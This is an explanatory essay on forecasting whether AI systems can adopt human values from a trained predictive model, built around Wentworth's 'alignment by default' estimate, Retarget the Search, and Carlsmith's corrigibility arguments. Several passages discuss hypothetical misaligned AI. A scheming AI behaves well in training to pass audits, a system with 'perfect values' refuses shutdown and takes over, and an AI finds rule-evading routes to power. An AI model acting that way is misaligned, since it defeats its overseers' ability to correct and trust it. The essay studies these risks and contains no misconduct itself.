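# Estimating the probability that AI systems can learn human values from a trained model

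## How a trained model could supply human values

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. One family of proposals, the learned-model approach, aims to do this without anyone having to write human values down. It starts with a model trained to predict text, images or other data about the world. Such a model has to predict people, and people act on their values, so a good enough predictor should contain some representation of those values. Proponents hope to find that representation, or to arrange later training so that the system comes to use it, and then to have the system act on it.

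Researchers disagree about how likely this approach is to work. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth (2020) estimated that one version has about a 10% chance of working. Judging such an estimate requires knowing what the proposal replaces and how its steps fit together.

### Why values are hard to write down

Engineers usually give a system its goal as a reward function or utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The system then looks for actions that make the number large. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay from 2018, calls the task of defining the behaviour we want from an AI the "specification problem". It sets aside practical obstacles by assuming the designer has infinite computing power and can ask a human any number of questions. Even then, the designer is unlikely to succeed by thinking hard and writing down the rule, because small errors in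 it can lead to bad results.

One difficulty is making a goal refer to the right thing. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth imagines wanting a tree he planted to be healthy. He wants the actual tree to be healthy, which is different from wanting to believe that it is. But "the tree" is a concept in his mental model of the garden, and nobody has a general method for getting from a concept in someone's head to the thing in the world it refers to. Giving a machine his goal would require such a method. Kindness or dignity would presumably be harder to translate than a tree. *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth's first research plan, lists among the field's open questions what human values are and what type of mathematical object could describe them.

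Machine learning is good at narrowing a vast space of hypotheses down to one that fits the data, so perhaps suitable data could supply the specification. This is the idea behind ambitious value learning, which *What is ambitious value learning?* describes as inferring, from human behaviour, an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about. The aim is called "ambitious" because the function should be good enough that an AI far more capable than people could maximise it and leave them better off than they could have made themselves.

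A commenter under the essay doubted that using data avoids the original difficulty. Even if the instruction is "Learn what the humans want from what they did", somebody still has to specify what counts as a human, what to do when a human is inconsistent, and how to infer goals from actions or brains, and they could get any of these wrong. *New year, new research agenda post* addresses roughly this problem. It aims to understand human preferences well enough to write down a principled way of modelling people, one that includes their preferences about how they are modelled.

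### Three routes from data to values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants by looking for a reward that would explain its behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning an engineer supplies the reward. Much of this work aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance. To do better than people, a system has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* summarises a result showing that it is impossible to infer both from behaviour without extra assumptions. For example, a businessman who pursues profit competently and one who wants to lose money but gets every decision backwards will run identical firms. Researchers can assume a particular pattern of mistakes, such as people discounting the future in a certain lopsided way, but humans are complicated enough that any such model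 will be wrong somewhere. Wentworth had a similar problem with a much simpler organism. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes his search for a basic probabilistic model in the equations for how *E. coli* bacteria navigate by chemical signals. The search was numerically unstable because his conditions left far too much open about which parts of the equations matched which parts of the model.

A system can be trained on direct human ratings, usually through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or compare the system's outputs, and training pushes it towards outputs like those they preferred. RLHF overlaps with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), since a rating is also behaviour from which one can infer a preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys the connection for language models. Ratings are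 a proxy for human values, meaning a measurable stand-in that agrees with them only partly. The two can differ even when raters are careful and sincere. Wentworth describes a person who sincerely believes he loves something that in fact makes him miserable. He tells the AI he loves it, the AI arranges for more of it, he responds with praise, and the praise strengthens the behaviour. More rounds of feedback don't help, because he never notices that anything is wrong.

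The learned-model approach uses the concepts of a model that has already learned to predict. Human labels then only need to identify which of those concepts is the relevant one, rather than teach the system what values are from scratch. This is the approach's whole appeal, and it also means that the approach depends a good deal on which concepts the predictive model contains.

### From prediction to action

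A small experiment in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) went through all the steps of the learned-model approach with a concept much easier than human values. It used a language model that read product reviews one byte at a time.

The first step is predictive training. The model receives part of the data and predicts the rest, such as the next character of a review, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever the prediction is wrong. Researchers call this unsupervised learning because nobody tells the model what the data means. Training rewards only prediction, so any concepts that form in the model form because they help it predict.

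When a neural network processes an input, each of its units takes on a value, called an activation, and some activations track features of the world. Radford and colleagues found a single unit that tracked sentiment (whether a reviewer was pleased or displeased), though they had not trained the model to detect it. The part or pattern in a model that corresponds to something outside it is called that thing's embedding, and an embedding is simple if it takes little information to specify. The sentiment unit is about as simple as an embedding can be, since its number is enough to specify it. Wentworth expects the embedding of human values to be more complex than that, but he thinks a fairly simple one is plausible.

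Next, somebody or something has to find the model's embedding of human values. One way is to use labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer. Radford and colleagues needed only a handful of labelled reviews to match strong systems trained on full labelled datasets, because their labels only had to connect an existing feature to the word "positive". The other way is to use an interpretability tool, which helps work out what the parts of a network represent. Wentworth discusses both in *Alignment By Default*, and warns that researchers using interpretability tools might not recognise an embedding of values, because they don't yet know what kind of object it would be.

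Wentworth's main scenario relies indirectly on labels. Engineers take the predictive model and train it further on ratings or some other imperfect record of what people want. Since the model already contains a simple embedding of human values, using that embedding may be the easiest way to score well on the new task. The system would then use human values to predict the data that was meant to approximate them. For this to happen, the data must be good enough to point towards values but too noisy for the system to learn how raters actually produce their scores, because knowing that would predict the scores even better. Wentworth says there may be no data that meets both conditions.

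Last, the embedding has to direct what the system does. The sentiment unit directly influenced the text the model generated, which is somewhat encouraging. But making a paragraph more cheerful is very different from choosing actions in the world, and people rarely disagree about whether a review is favourable. The experiment shows that the steps can work together, but it provides little evidence about whether they would for something as contested as human values.

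### The forest and the tree

Even when a model represents something, finding the representation is a substantial problem. Wentworth uses a forest to explain why.

A physics simulation that tracks every molecule in the forest contains all the information there is about the trees, and it can predict which leaves will fall and which trunks will rot. But it represents the forest as an enormous list of molecules, with no entry for a tree. Even if its predictions were perfect, someone who wanted to use it to count the trees or keep them healthy would still have to supply a rule that identifies trees from the positions of molecules. This rule is the embedding, and for a simulation of this kind it would be very complicated.

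The same holds if we replace the forest with a town and the trees with its inhabitants' values. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of the townspeople would predict what they choose, approve of and regret. It would contain their values in the same sense that the people themselves do. But an engineer who wanted to use those values as a target would find no identifiable part of the simulation that represents them. Wentworth concludes that any sufficiently good predictor contains human values in this weak sense, and that the hard part is specifying where they are.

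Real neural networks look more promising than the physics simulation. Across a fair range of designs and datasets, researchers find that "tree" has a simple embedding, such as one neuron or one direction in the space of activations. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about a thing that matters far away from it, so many different learners are likely to form it. A network with limited capacity can't represent every molecule, so it needs such summaries. The result for trees gives some reason for optimism about values, but it doesn't show that the same holds for them.

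### Retarget the Search

In the scenario above, ordinary training determines which concept the system uses, and nobody checks the result. Researchers could instead search the model's internal concepts for a suitable target and connect the system's planning to it by hand. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search".

The proposal assumes that the AI has formed an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends. It also assumes that the AI has developed a general-purpose search process, a component that looks for ways to achieve whatever goal it is given. Researchers would locate both and set the concept as the search process's goal. If this worked, the designers would have set the goal directly, which would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training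 leaves a system with a different goal from the one its designers trained it for.

Wentworth acknowledges that someone still has to choose the right target, and he would not trust the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. The target might also stop being coherent as the AI revises its picture of the world. He suspects that the target would have to be composed in the AI's internal language, like a sentence, rather than found ready-made, and he guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express there than "human values".

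The liveliest argument under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* was about the second assumption. One critic pointed out that no real system can compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever generated those ten, and changing the goal at the final step would not change that generator. Wentworth replied that the shortcuts a search depends on are often general. For example, straight-line distance, ignoring walls, is a rough guide to a maze for any start and finish. He also described a colleague who, in one job, had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, which looks a lot like one search process taking on new targets. Another commenter answered with the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Much of its strength lies in knowledge about winning, and its tables of solved endgames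 would be useless if its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible.

The first critic eventually granted that a trained system could have the structure Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks. That position seems fair, since mazes and chess engines provide examples of both cases. It remains unclear how much of its competence an advanced AI would keep if its goal changed.

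The proposal has since become the last step of Wentworth's research plan. In 2021, *The Plan* called for ambitious value learning because he considered it the best-case outcome, and gave the whole programme better than even odds of working in time. *The Plan − 2022 Update* kept ambitious value learning as the long-term aim but no longer as the main target for early systems. The choice of target would instead depend on what an AI's internal language turned out to express naturally. Candidates included human values and corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's disposition to accept correction from the people in charge of it.

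*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) keeps the same outline: clear up the basic confusions about agency and abstraction, build interpretability that holds up in new situations, look through the AI's concepts for a good target, and retarget the search. The work is still at the beginning of that list. Wentworth regards natural abstraction as the bottleneck, and counts one solid mathematical foothold on it so far, a theory of "natural latents". He is mainly looking for the next one, and writes that he doesn't yet know what it will look like. By his account, the less understood half of the problem is how trained networks represent the structure of their environment, which is the part retargeting would depend on most directly. A commenter on the update suggested that concepts such as love and humour depend on having a human sort of mind and may not come naturally to an AI. Shallow Review's *Natural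 abstractions* puts the agenda at the equivalent of one to ten full-time staff.

### Four conditions

Four conditions must hold, whether researchers retarget a search by hand or rely on training. The trained model must contain a usable embedding of human values (representation). The available data or tools must pick out that embedding and not a similar one (identification). The embedding they pick out must govern the finished system's behaviour (adoption). It must also still track human values when a system searches hard for outcomes that score well on it (robustness).

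## Stating what would count as success

All four conditions mention human values, but people use that phrase to mean very different things. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, gives the standard definition of value alignment as the challenge of making AI systems pursue goals or encode values that "in some sense" match human values and interests. Until forecasters say which sense they mean, it is hard to know what their probabilities refer to, and one person's 10% might not conflict with another's 60%.

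In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gives a 10% chance that ordinary training happens to produce one AI, or a handful, pursuing a basically correct model of human values, and about half that for the long run. One reviewer thought 10% was much too high. But the reviewer had first set aside what happens "by default" and asked whether Wentworth had described a path to aligned superintelligence, which is harder to achieve. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about which event the probability describes, and neither defined the event precisely enough to show how much of the disagreement comes from each.

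To define success, a forecaster has to choose whose values count and in what sense, how closely the system must match them, how much power the system has, how long its good behaviour must last, and who could check.

### Whose values, and in which sense

The values could be those of one user, a company, a country or everybody, and people disagree enough for the choice to matter. Wentworth remarks that values vary across cultures much more than the idea of a tree does. An AI that served one person's values perfectly would count as a success under a definition that covered only that person, but it might be a disaster for everyone else.

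The same reviewer separated two meanings of "human values". The first is the values an ideal philosopher would define after the Long Reflection, an imagined period in which humanity works out what matters before doing anything irreversible. The reviewer had no concrete idea what these values are, and doubted being able to recognise ten examples. The second is whatever people have in mind when they say "human values". A model trained on enough text will have a concept for that, whether or not the theory of natural abstractions is right. Researchers could input the phrase "human values" and see which neurons activate. The reviewer expected this to fail, but expected Wentworth's labelled examples to fail too.

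The everyday concept is also "a horrific mess". If an AI maximised human values as the average YouTube video uses the words, the reviewer would expect a lot of performative virtue and in-group signalling, and not much improvement in the world. So the meaning that a model is most likely to represent is a bad target for a powerful optimiser, and nobody can identify the philosopher's meaning, which might be worth optimising. A forecaster can easily mix up the two without noticing, by giving a high probability that the model represents human values in the everyday sense, then a high probability that acting on human values in the philosopher's sense would go well. Multiplying these probabilities doesn't give the chance of success, because they are about different concepts.

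Wentworth accepted much of this. He is fairly confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields. He is much less confident that the values themselves are natural abstractions, and says that nearly everyone he discussed the essay with missed this distinction.

Even a perfect match with human values might not lead to a good outcome. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral track record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, and that it isn't obvious what to align AI with instead. "The system does what people want" and "things turn out well" therefore need separate probabilities.

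### What kind of thing values are

Vanessa Kosoy, who also reviewed *Alignment By Default*, suggested that human values might not be a utility function. Inverse reinforcement learning would then be looking for the wrong "type signature" (a programmer's term for the kind of object something is), and she thought the learned-model approach would need the right one too. Wentworth replied that his approach doesn't have to assume a utility function. He said it works with whatever people have, as long as that takes little extra information to specify in a model that already has the everyday concepts. This is a reasonable answer about training, but someone writing a success statement still has to say what the system's representation should match.

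Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), object to using either preferences or utility functions to represent human values. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean by words like "fair" or "kind", and that some values may have no common scale. They propose that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Success would then depend more on whether the system does its job properly than on how accurately it copies somebody's preferences.

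Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell begin by observing that people are often wrong about their own values, like the man who praised an AI for giving him more of what made him miserable. On their account, the brain's reward signals are evidence about a person's values, much as sights and sounds are evidence about the world, and can likewise mislead. For example, a diner enjoys a dish, then feels disgusted when she learns that it is made of ant larvae. On reflection, she may attribute the disgust to a built-in aversion to insects and still think the dish is good.

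Some commenters doubted that human values are definite enough to be learned. Some people would happily enter a machine that gave them perfect experiences, while others are horrified by the idea, and it isn't clear what evidence could show that either group had misread its own values. Wentworth allowed that the evidence may never settle such questions completely. If that's right, two careful judges who knew everything about a person could still disagree about whether an AI had matched her values. A statement of what counts as success needs a rule for these cases, such as accepting any reading of her values that she would endorse after thinking about it.

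### How exact the match must be

The main argument for an exact match is the fragility of value. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that if an AI optimises hard enough for slightly wrong values, it will produce a world worth almost nothing to people.

Suppose U is the true utility function and V is a slightly wrong copy. U and V rise and fall together across the outcomes that people ordinarily encounter. A superintelligence looking for the outcome with the highest V searches a far larger set, most of it unlike anything in ordinary experience, and U and V may not be correlated there. If they are statistically independent over that set, then knowing that some outcome x* has the highest possible V gives no information about U(x*), and the best guess for U(x*) is the average of U over the whole set. That average is close to zero, because most of the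 set consists of more or less random arrangements of matter. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises it.

The conclusion depends on U and V diverging completely or almost completely, which the argument assumes more than it proves. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, mentions a further exception, that the world might keep some value if the AI gave real weight to something that was exactly right. He also points out that the same reasoning applies to people. No two humans have identical values, and nobody's values stay the same for life, so by this argument a world optimised for your neighbour's values should be nearly worthless to you. That is either a reason to doubt the argument or a reason to worry about other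 people's values too. But AI systems probably differ from people much more than people differ from each other, which limits the comparison.

Yudkowsky now expects a larger gap between an AI's values and ours. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that current methods will probably produce an AI whose goals looked about right in training but whose favourite outcomes are entirely different from ours, rather than one that cares about love and happiness but not music.

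### Sovereigns and assistants

Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that value is fragile when an AI cares about long-run outcomes and optimises for them extremely hard. But he doesn't think researchers should build such an AI. He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between a sovereign AI and a corrigible one. A sovereign AI wants exactly what people would want on ideal reflection, so they could let it run the whole future without being able to stop it. A corrigible AI has imperfect values but somehow still doesn't take over. Carlsmith's own aim is close to corrigibility. He wants an assistant that follows instructions and doesn't go rogue, which would include resisting shutdown. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* likewise defines a solution without assuming that AI systems share our values.

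An assistant of this kind is safe mainly because there are things it won't do. Carlsmith compares it to a person with a rule against lying. She rejects any action that would be a lie, even when telling the truth now will lead her to tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies.

One AI might be motivated by honesty and another by "schmonesty", a slightly alien concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The honest AI is safe partly because it won't lie to gain power. Carlsmith sees no reason to conclude that the schmonest AI is dangerous. Schmonesty only has to lead the AI to act safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets, however strange the concept is in other cases. People's concepts of honesty also differ, and people still mostly manage to trust each other.

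He thinks this is more like recognising cats than like designing the most cat-like picture possible. An image classifier with a rather inhuman notion of a cat can make mistakes that no person would make and still label nearly all new photographs correctly. The strangeness of its notion would matter much more if it had to search for the picture that fitted that notion best. A rule against going rogue works as a filter on actions, so on this view errors in the rule matter less than errors in a goal that the AI is maximising.

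To show that assistants also need exact values, someone would have to argue for what Carlsmith calls the fragility of corrigibility. This is the claim that a slight change in an AI's decision rules, with no effect in training or testing, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power afterwards. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a good argument for this claim and would like to.

### The case against the looser standard

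Carlsmith raises most of the objections himself. Companies will want AIs that pursue goals over years, such as making a lot of money, and every safety rule is an obstacle to an AI with such a goal. If it can't lie, it may look for a plan that does the same damage without technically lying. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. The problem gets worse as more routes to power become available. A thoroughly human conscience wouldn't solve it, because a sufficiently capable AI could look for a route that its conscience allowed.

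The rules also need enough weight that a large prize won't override them, but not so much that the AI becomes too cautious to be useful. The AI's concepts may also change as it learns. A notion of lying formed under one picture of the world might not apply cleanly under a better one, much as ideas from Newton's physics don't carry over neatly to quantum mechanics.

Scheming is a more serious difficulty, since a scheming AI behaves well in training in order to be trusted later. The schmonesty example assumes that the AI is not scheming, but in a real system somebody would have to show this.

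Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares also argue that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training, simply because it would have more options. Carlsmith hopes that developers can increase an AI's abilities only where it has no chance to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. This could work, but only if developers are patient.

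MIRI researchers have also tried to specify a corrigible mind. *Why corrigibility is hard and important* describes a concerted attempt that brought in some very capable people, including some who had thought it obviously not that hard in a toy environment. According to its author, who was recalling a draft passage from memory, MIRI's strong confidence that the problem is hard really comes from the intuitions it gained in this attempt. This is some evidence for an outsider, but it's hard to say how much, because intuitions can't be passed on the way a proof can. Carlsmith suspects the work was too narrow. Much of it was a search for a utility maximiser that would accept being switched off, and he thinks corrigibility will turn out to be a different kind of motivation.

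Max Harms, also at MIRI, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the only safe design is an AI that defers entirely to its operators and has no views about how the world should be. He expects any such views, even ones we agree with, to become distorted as the AI improves itself. If he is right, giving an AI human values is a mistake even when the learned model of those values is accurate.

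Carlsmith seems right that "it will try to take over" doesn't follow from "its motives are somewhat alien". But the lack of a good argument that corrigibility is fragile isn't evidence that it's robust, and he calls relying on alien motives in a superintelligence "extremely dangerous". His case is strongest for AIs of intermediate ability with few opportunities to do serious harm.

### Power, time and checking

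How exact the match must be therefore depends on what the AI can do. An AI with a slight interest in taking over may not try if the attempt would be difficult and failure would leave it worse off, but the same interest could be enough if taking over were easy. A claim that a system is safe is incomplete without a description of the system's capabilities, tools and permissions.

The period a forecast covers matters because AIs may help to build their successors. Wentworth worries that small errors will grow from one generation to the next, because a system that tries to look helpful, without quite being helpful, will design a successor that is better at looking helpful. He therefore has reason to want a nearly perfect match to human values even if value isn't fragile. Carlsmith is more hopeful, and thinks imperfect but mostly obedient AIs could do enough alignment research to make the next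 generation safer. This dispute heavily affects forecasts about the coming century, but not forecasts about one system over one year.

Wentworth says that even if alignment by default worked, nobody would be able to tell for sure. A forecaster can define success as auditors finding nothing wrong or as nothing being wrong, but should say which, because a scheming AI would try to bring about the first without the second.

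### Three statements for one proposal

Suppose a company fine-tunes a large predictive model on human ratings, hoping that the resulting system will act on the model's own representation of human values. The company plans to use the system as a research assistant for a year. "It works" could mean three things here.

| Statement | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Weak | For that year, with the tools and restrictions its operators have chosen, the system does the research they ask for and never tries to escape oversight or gain power they haven't granted. |
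| Middling | The weak statement is true, and the system behaves this way because it acts on a representation of human values that agrees with its operators' considered judgement in the situations it meets that year. |
| Strict | The middling statement is true, and the representation matches what humanity would endorse after long reflection, so closely that people could safely remove every restriction and let the system optimise the future without limit. |

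An auditor with complete logs could check most of the weak statement at the end of the year. Checking the intermediate statement would also require interpretability tools good enough to show which representation caused the behaviour. Nobody could check the strict statement in time for the result to matter.

If the strict statement is true then so is the middling one, and if the middling one is true then so is the weak one. This fixes the order of the probabilities. The middling statement can come true along with the strict one or without it, so

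P(middling) = P(strict) + P(middling but not strict).

The last term can't be negative, so P(middling) is at least as large as P(strict). By the same reasoning, P(weak) is at least as large as P(middling).

In an invented example, a forecaster gives 2% for the strict standard, 15% for the middling one and 60% for the weak one. This implies a 13% chance that the system meets the middling standard but not the strict one, a 45% chance that it meets only the weak one, and a 40% chance that it meets none. A second forecaster gives 20% for strict and 10% for middling. He should be willing to buy a ticket for 20 cents that pays a dollar if the system meets the strict standard, and to sell one for 10 cents that pays a dollar if it meets the middling standard. These trades leave him 10 cents down. If the system meets the strict standard, it also meets the middling one, so he collects a dollar and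 pays one out. If it meets the middling standard but not the strict one, he pays out a dollar and collects nothing. Otherwise neither ticket pays. He loses at least 10 cents in every case.

The ordering holds only because each statement contains the one before it. Suppose the strict statement were instead "the system has perfect values". A system with perfect values might decide that the world would be better off if it took charge, and refuse to be shut down in its first month. Carlsmith points out that a sovereign AI does take over, even though things then go well. The strict statement would then be true and the weak one false, so either could be the more probable.

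The 45% also includes every case in which the assistant behaves well for some other reason, such as tight restrictions or a lucky proxy like schmonesty. Quoting the first forecaster's 60% as the chance that the learned-model approach works would wrongly credit the approach with all of these cases. Wentworth's 10% is the chance that the AI will pursue a basically correct model of human values, and he thinks such an AI could design its successor without the errors growing. His standard falls somewhere between the middling and strict statements, so his estimate is consistent with a 60% chance that next year's assistant behaves well.

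## Splitting the estimate into conditions

Wentworth combined two estimates to get his 10%. Someone who disagrees with the total can therefore identify which estimate they dispute and how much that estimate affects it. The same method works for any proposal of this kind, including those whose supporters have given only a total.

### The chain rule

When success requires several things to happen, its probability is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given that the first has happened, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. This is the chain rule. Let R, I and A stand for the representation, identification and adoption conditions, and let H stand for robustness (the embedding "holds up"). Then

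P(R, I, A and H) = P(R) × P(I | R) × P(A | R and I) × P(H | R, I and A),

where the vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact whatever order the conditions come in. It's easiest to follow the order of the proposal's steps, because each estimate can then take the earlier steps as done. To estimate adoption, for example, a forecaster imagines a model that represents human values and data that pick out the representation, then asks how often the finished system would act on it.

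The easiest mistake is to forget that each probability after the first should assume the earlier conditions are met. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a model contains a usable embedding of human values. If it does, there is a 15% chance that further training produces a system that acts on the embedding, and if it doesn't, there is no chance. Someone who is asked how likely training is to produce such a system, without being told to assume the embedding exists, should answer 0.7 × 0.15, or 10.5%. That answer already accounts for the chance that the embedding is missing, so multiplying it by 70% again, which gives about 7%, counts the same risk twice.

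Success at an earlier step can also make later steps more likely to succeed. If human values have a very simple embedding, it will probably be easier to pick out using labelled data. P(I | R) is then higher than P(I), and a forecaster who multiplies the unconditional probabilities will get too low an estimate.

The product is the probability of success by this route only, so the probability of a good outcome by any route is at least as high and could be much higher.

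### Wentworth's two steps

Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, will end up with a simple embedding of human values. He argues in *Alignment By Default* that "human" is a natural abstraction for the same reason that "tree" is, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He expects a model's information about humans to divide approximately into parts, one of which is their values. He is also impressed by how often fairly crude systems have learned natural abstractions in practice.

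He is most doubtful about that division into parts, since he isn't sure how to think about the properties of an abstraction as opposed to the abstraction itself. He is also quite doubtful that natural abstraction is the right way to think about the topic. Even if it isn't, he thinks there is a reasonable chance of a simple embedding, because networks plainly have simple embeddings of many other complicated things.

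The 70% is therefore a sum over two cases, one where the theory is right and one where it's wrong. Wentworth doesn't give numbers for the cases, but invented ones show how the sum works. If the theory has a 75% chance of being right, and a simple embedding is 80% likely if it's right and 40% likely if it's wrong, then

P(R) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

A forecaster with these numbers who then saw the theory refuted should lower their estimate from 70% to 40%, not to zero.

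For the second step, Wentworth assumes that the embedding exists and gives a 10–20% chance that training on a proxy produces an aligned system. He thinks the great majority of objectives people use in training wouldn't work, because even a little data would distinguish them from human values. He hopes that people will eventually find one that works by trying various objectives and keeping the AIs that seem to do roughly what they want.

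He also expects the main failure here. Keeping the AIs that seem to work selects for seeming to work, and nothing in the scenario would distinguish the AIs that do work from those that only seem to. He calls this deception, though he says it needn't be intentional.

The arithmetic is easy to check:

0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

Of 1,000 imagined futures, 700 contain a model with a simple embedding, and 70 to 140 of those lead to an aligned system. That is a range of 7% to 14%, so "about 10%" is a fair summary.

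The essay's closing summary repeats the 10–20% but leaves out the assumption that the embedding exists. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, reproduced the summary with only small changes and also left out the assumption. Taken literally, the summary gives 10–20% as the overall probability, which doesn't fit very well with a total of about 10%. The body of the essay makes clear that the 10–20% assumes the embedding exists.

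Trial and error only helps if nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. Wentworth mentions this assumption when he names the main failure, but he doesn't say whether the 10–20% already includes the risk that it's false. If the figure does include that risk, and people have an even chance of being able to experiment safely for long enough, the second step would have a 20–40% chance of success in the futures where they can. Someone who is confident that developers will be careful should use the higher range, and someone who reads the 10–20% as already assuming safe experiments should lower it to account for that risk.

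### From one AI to its successors

Wentworth's halving for the long term gives about 5%, or 3.5–7% if we carry the whole range through. In terms of the chain rule, he has added one more factor:

P(aligned in the long run | aligned at first) ≈ 0.5.

He knows of two main ways to get from one aligned AI to lasting alignment. People could find a method reliable enough to keep using as AI systems become more powerful. Or they could align one AI at roughly human level or above and have it work out better methods for its successors. Alignment by default has to rely on the second, because alignment that comes from ordinary training and some luck is unlikely to be reliable or to survive a large increase in capability.

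Wentworth finds this scary because nobody could be sure the first AI was aligned. He points out that a sure way to tell would be most of a solution to the alignment problem.

An AI can be aligned even if nobody can prove it, so not knowing whether it is aligned doesn't directly reduce the long-run figure. It matters because people might not trust the aligned AI with the work, or might give the same work to a misaligned AI that looks just as good. Wentworth mentions that the aligned AI could also make ordinary mistakes in designing its successor. However, he thinks an AI with a basically correct model of human values won't pass on growing errors the way one with a merely passable model would. Without this advantage, the factor would presumably be lower than a half.

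If the long run contains five handovers from one generation of AI to the next, and each is equally likely to succeed, a factor of a half implies that each has about an 87% chance of success, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. With twenty handovers, each needs nearly 97%. These figures are only illustrations, and the chances probably aren't equal, because a successor that is better at alignment research should make the next handover safer. Even so, how plausible a factor of a half is depends on the number of handovers.

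### What the 70% was about

In a later comment on someone else's essay about natural abstractions, Wentworth gave a different account of his first number. He said the 70% was his probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the *inputs* to human values (the things people care about) are natural abstractions. He said he would now give that at least 85%. He remained less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions. Elsewhere he has called himself agnostic about that and admitted that his essay explained the distinction badly.

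The essay's wording doesn't fit this account well. It gives a 70% chance that systems end up with "a simple embedding of human values", and its comparison with branching patterns is an argument about values, not about the things people value. The essay's 70% also includes some cases where the natural abstraction hypothesis is the wrong approach and the embedding exists anyway, whereas the number in the comment requires the hypothesis to be true. A reader of the essay alone would reasonably have taken the 70% to be about values, though Wentworth knows best what he meant.

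The difference affects the total because the second step assumes an embedding of values. If the first number only covers the inputs, the calculation is missing a link, and the chain should be

P(inputs) × P(values | inputs) × P(aligned system | values).

Wentworth hasn't given a number for the middle factor. As an illustration, put it at 50% and use 85% for the first factor:

0.85 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.04 and 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.09.

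The short-term estimate for the whole route falls from 7–14% to about 4–9%, even though Wentworth became more confident in the claim he says he was making. The change depends on the middle factor, the probability that a good model of what people care about makes their values easy to specify. If that probability is about 82%, the first two factors multiply to 70% and the total stays the same. A higher probability gives a total above Wentworth's original estimate.

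Setting the middle factor equal to the chance that values are a natural abstraction would make it too low. As Wentworth told Kosoy, the approach only needs values to take little extra information to specify once a model has the everyday concepts. A commenter made a similar point with shapes. Hardly any civilisations would come up with the shape of a human body on their own, as most would with a sphere, but any alien that had to deal with people would soon have a mental shorthand for it. Human values could be like the shape of the body. The commenter thought this would be enough for proposals that search a model's concepts for a target, but acknowledged that each person's preferences are unique and that there are several defensible ways to combine them.

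Another commenter, writing under the 2025 update to *The Plan*, gave a reason for a lower estimate. The commenter argued that how people's values develop as they learn and reflect depends on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different sort of mind might know what people value today but extend those values in a direction that people never would. The commenter thought researchers would need to aim at an indirect description of what people would come to want, and doubted that a model would form such a concept without being taught it. On this view, a forecaster could put the middle factor fairly high for the weak or middling statement and much lower for the strict one, but would find it hard to defend 50% for all three.

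### Fitting two steps to four conditions

Wentworth's first step covers the representation condition, or nearly all of it when both the inputs and the values are included. His second step has to cover most of the rest.

| Wentworth's estimate | What has to happen | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% | A predictive model contains a simple embedding of human values | Representation |
| 10–20%, given the first | Training on a proxy produces a system that uses the embedding and is aligned | Identification, adoption, and robustness for that system |
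| About half, given the first two | Later AI systems stay aligned | Robustness over time, and successful handovers |

The last row goes beyond the four conditions, which describe a single system. Whether that system's successors are aligned also depends on who builds them and how.

The second row contains three conditions, and even odds on each would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which is within Wentworth's range. His figure therefore seems less pessimistic than it first appears, because a forecaster could give every remaining step roughly even odds and arrive at a total of about 9%.

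Many other combinations give the same result but have very different practical consequences. Suppose one forecaster gives 20% for identification and 80% each for adoption and robustness, while another gives 20% for adoption and 80% each for identification and robustness. Both get 12.8% for the second step and, with 70% for the first, about 9% overall. If a new interpretability tool raises identification to 95% and changes nothing else, the first forecaster's total rises to about 43% and the second's to about 11%. Comparing only their original totals would hide this difference, which matters for deciding whether the tool is worth paying for.

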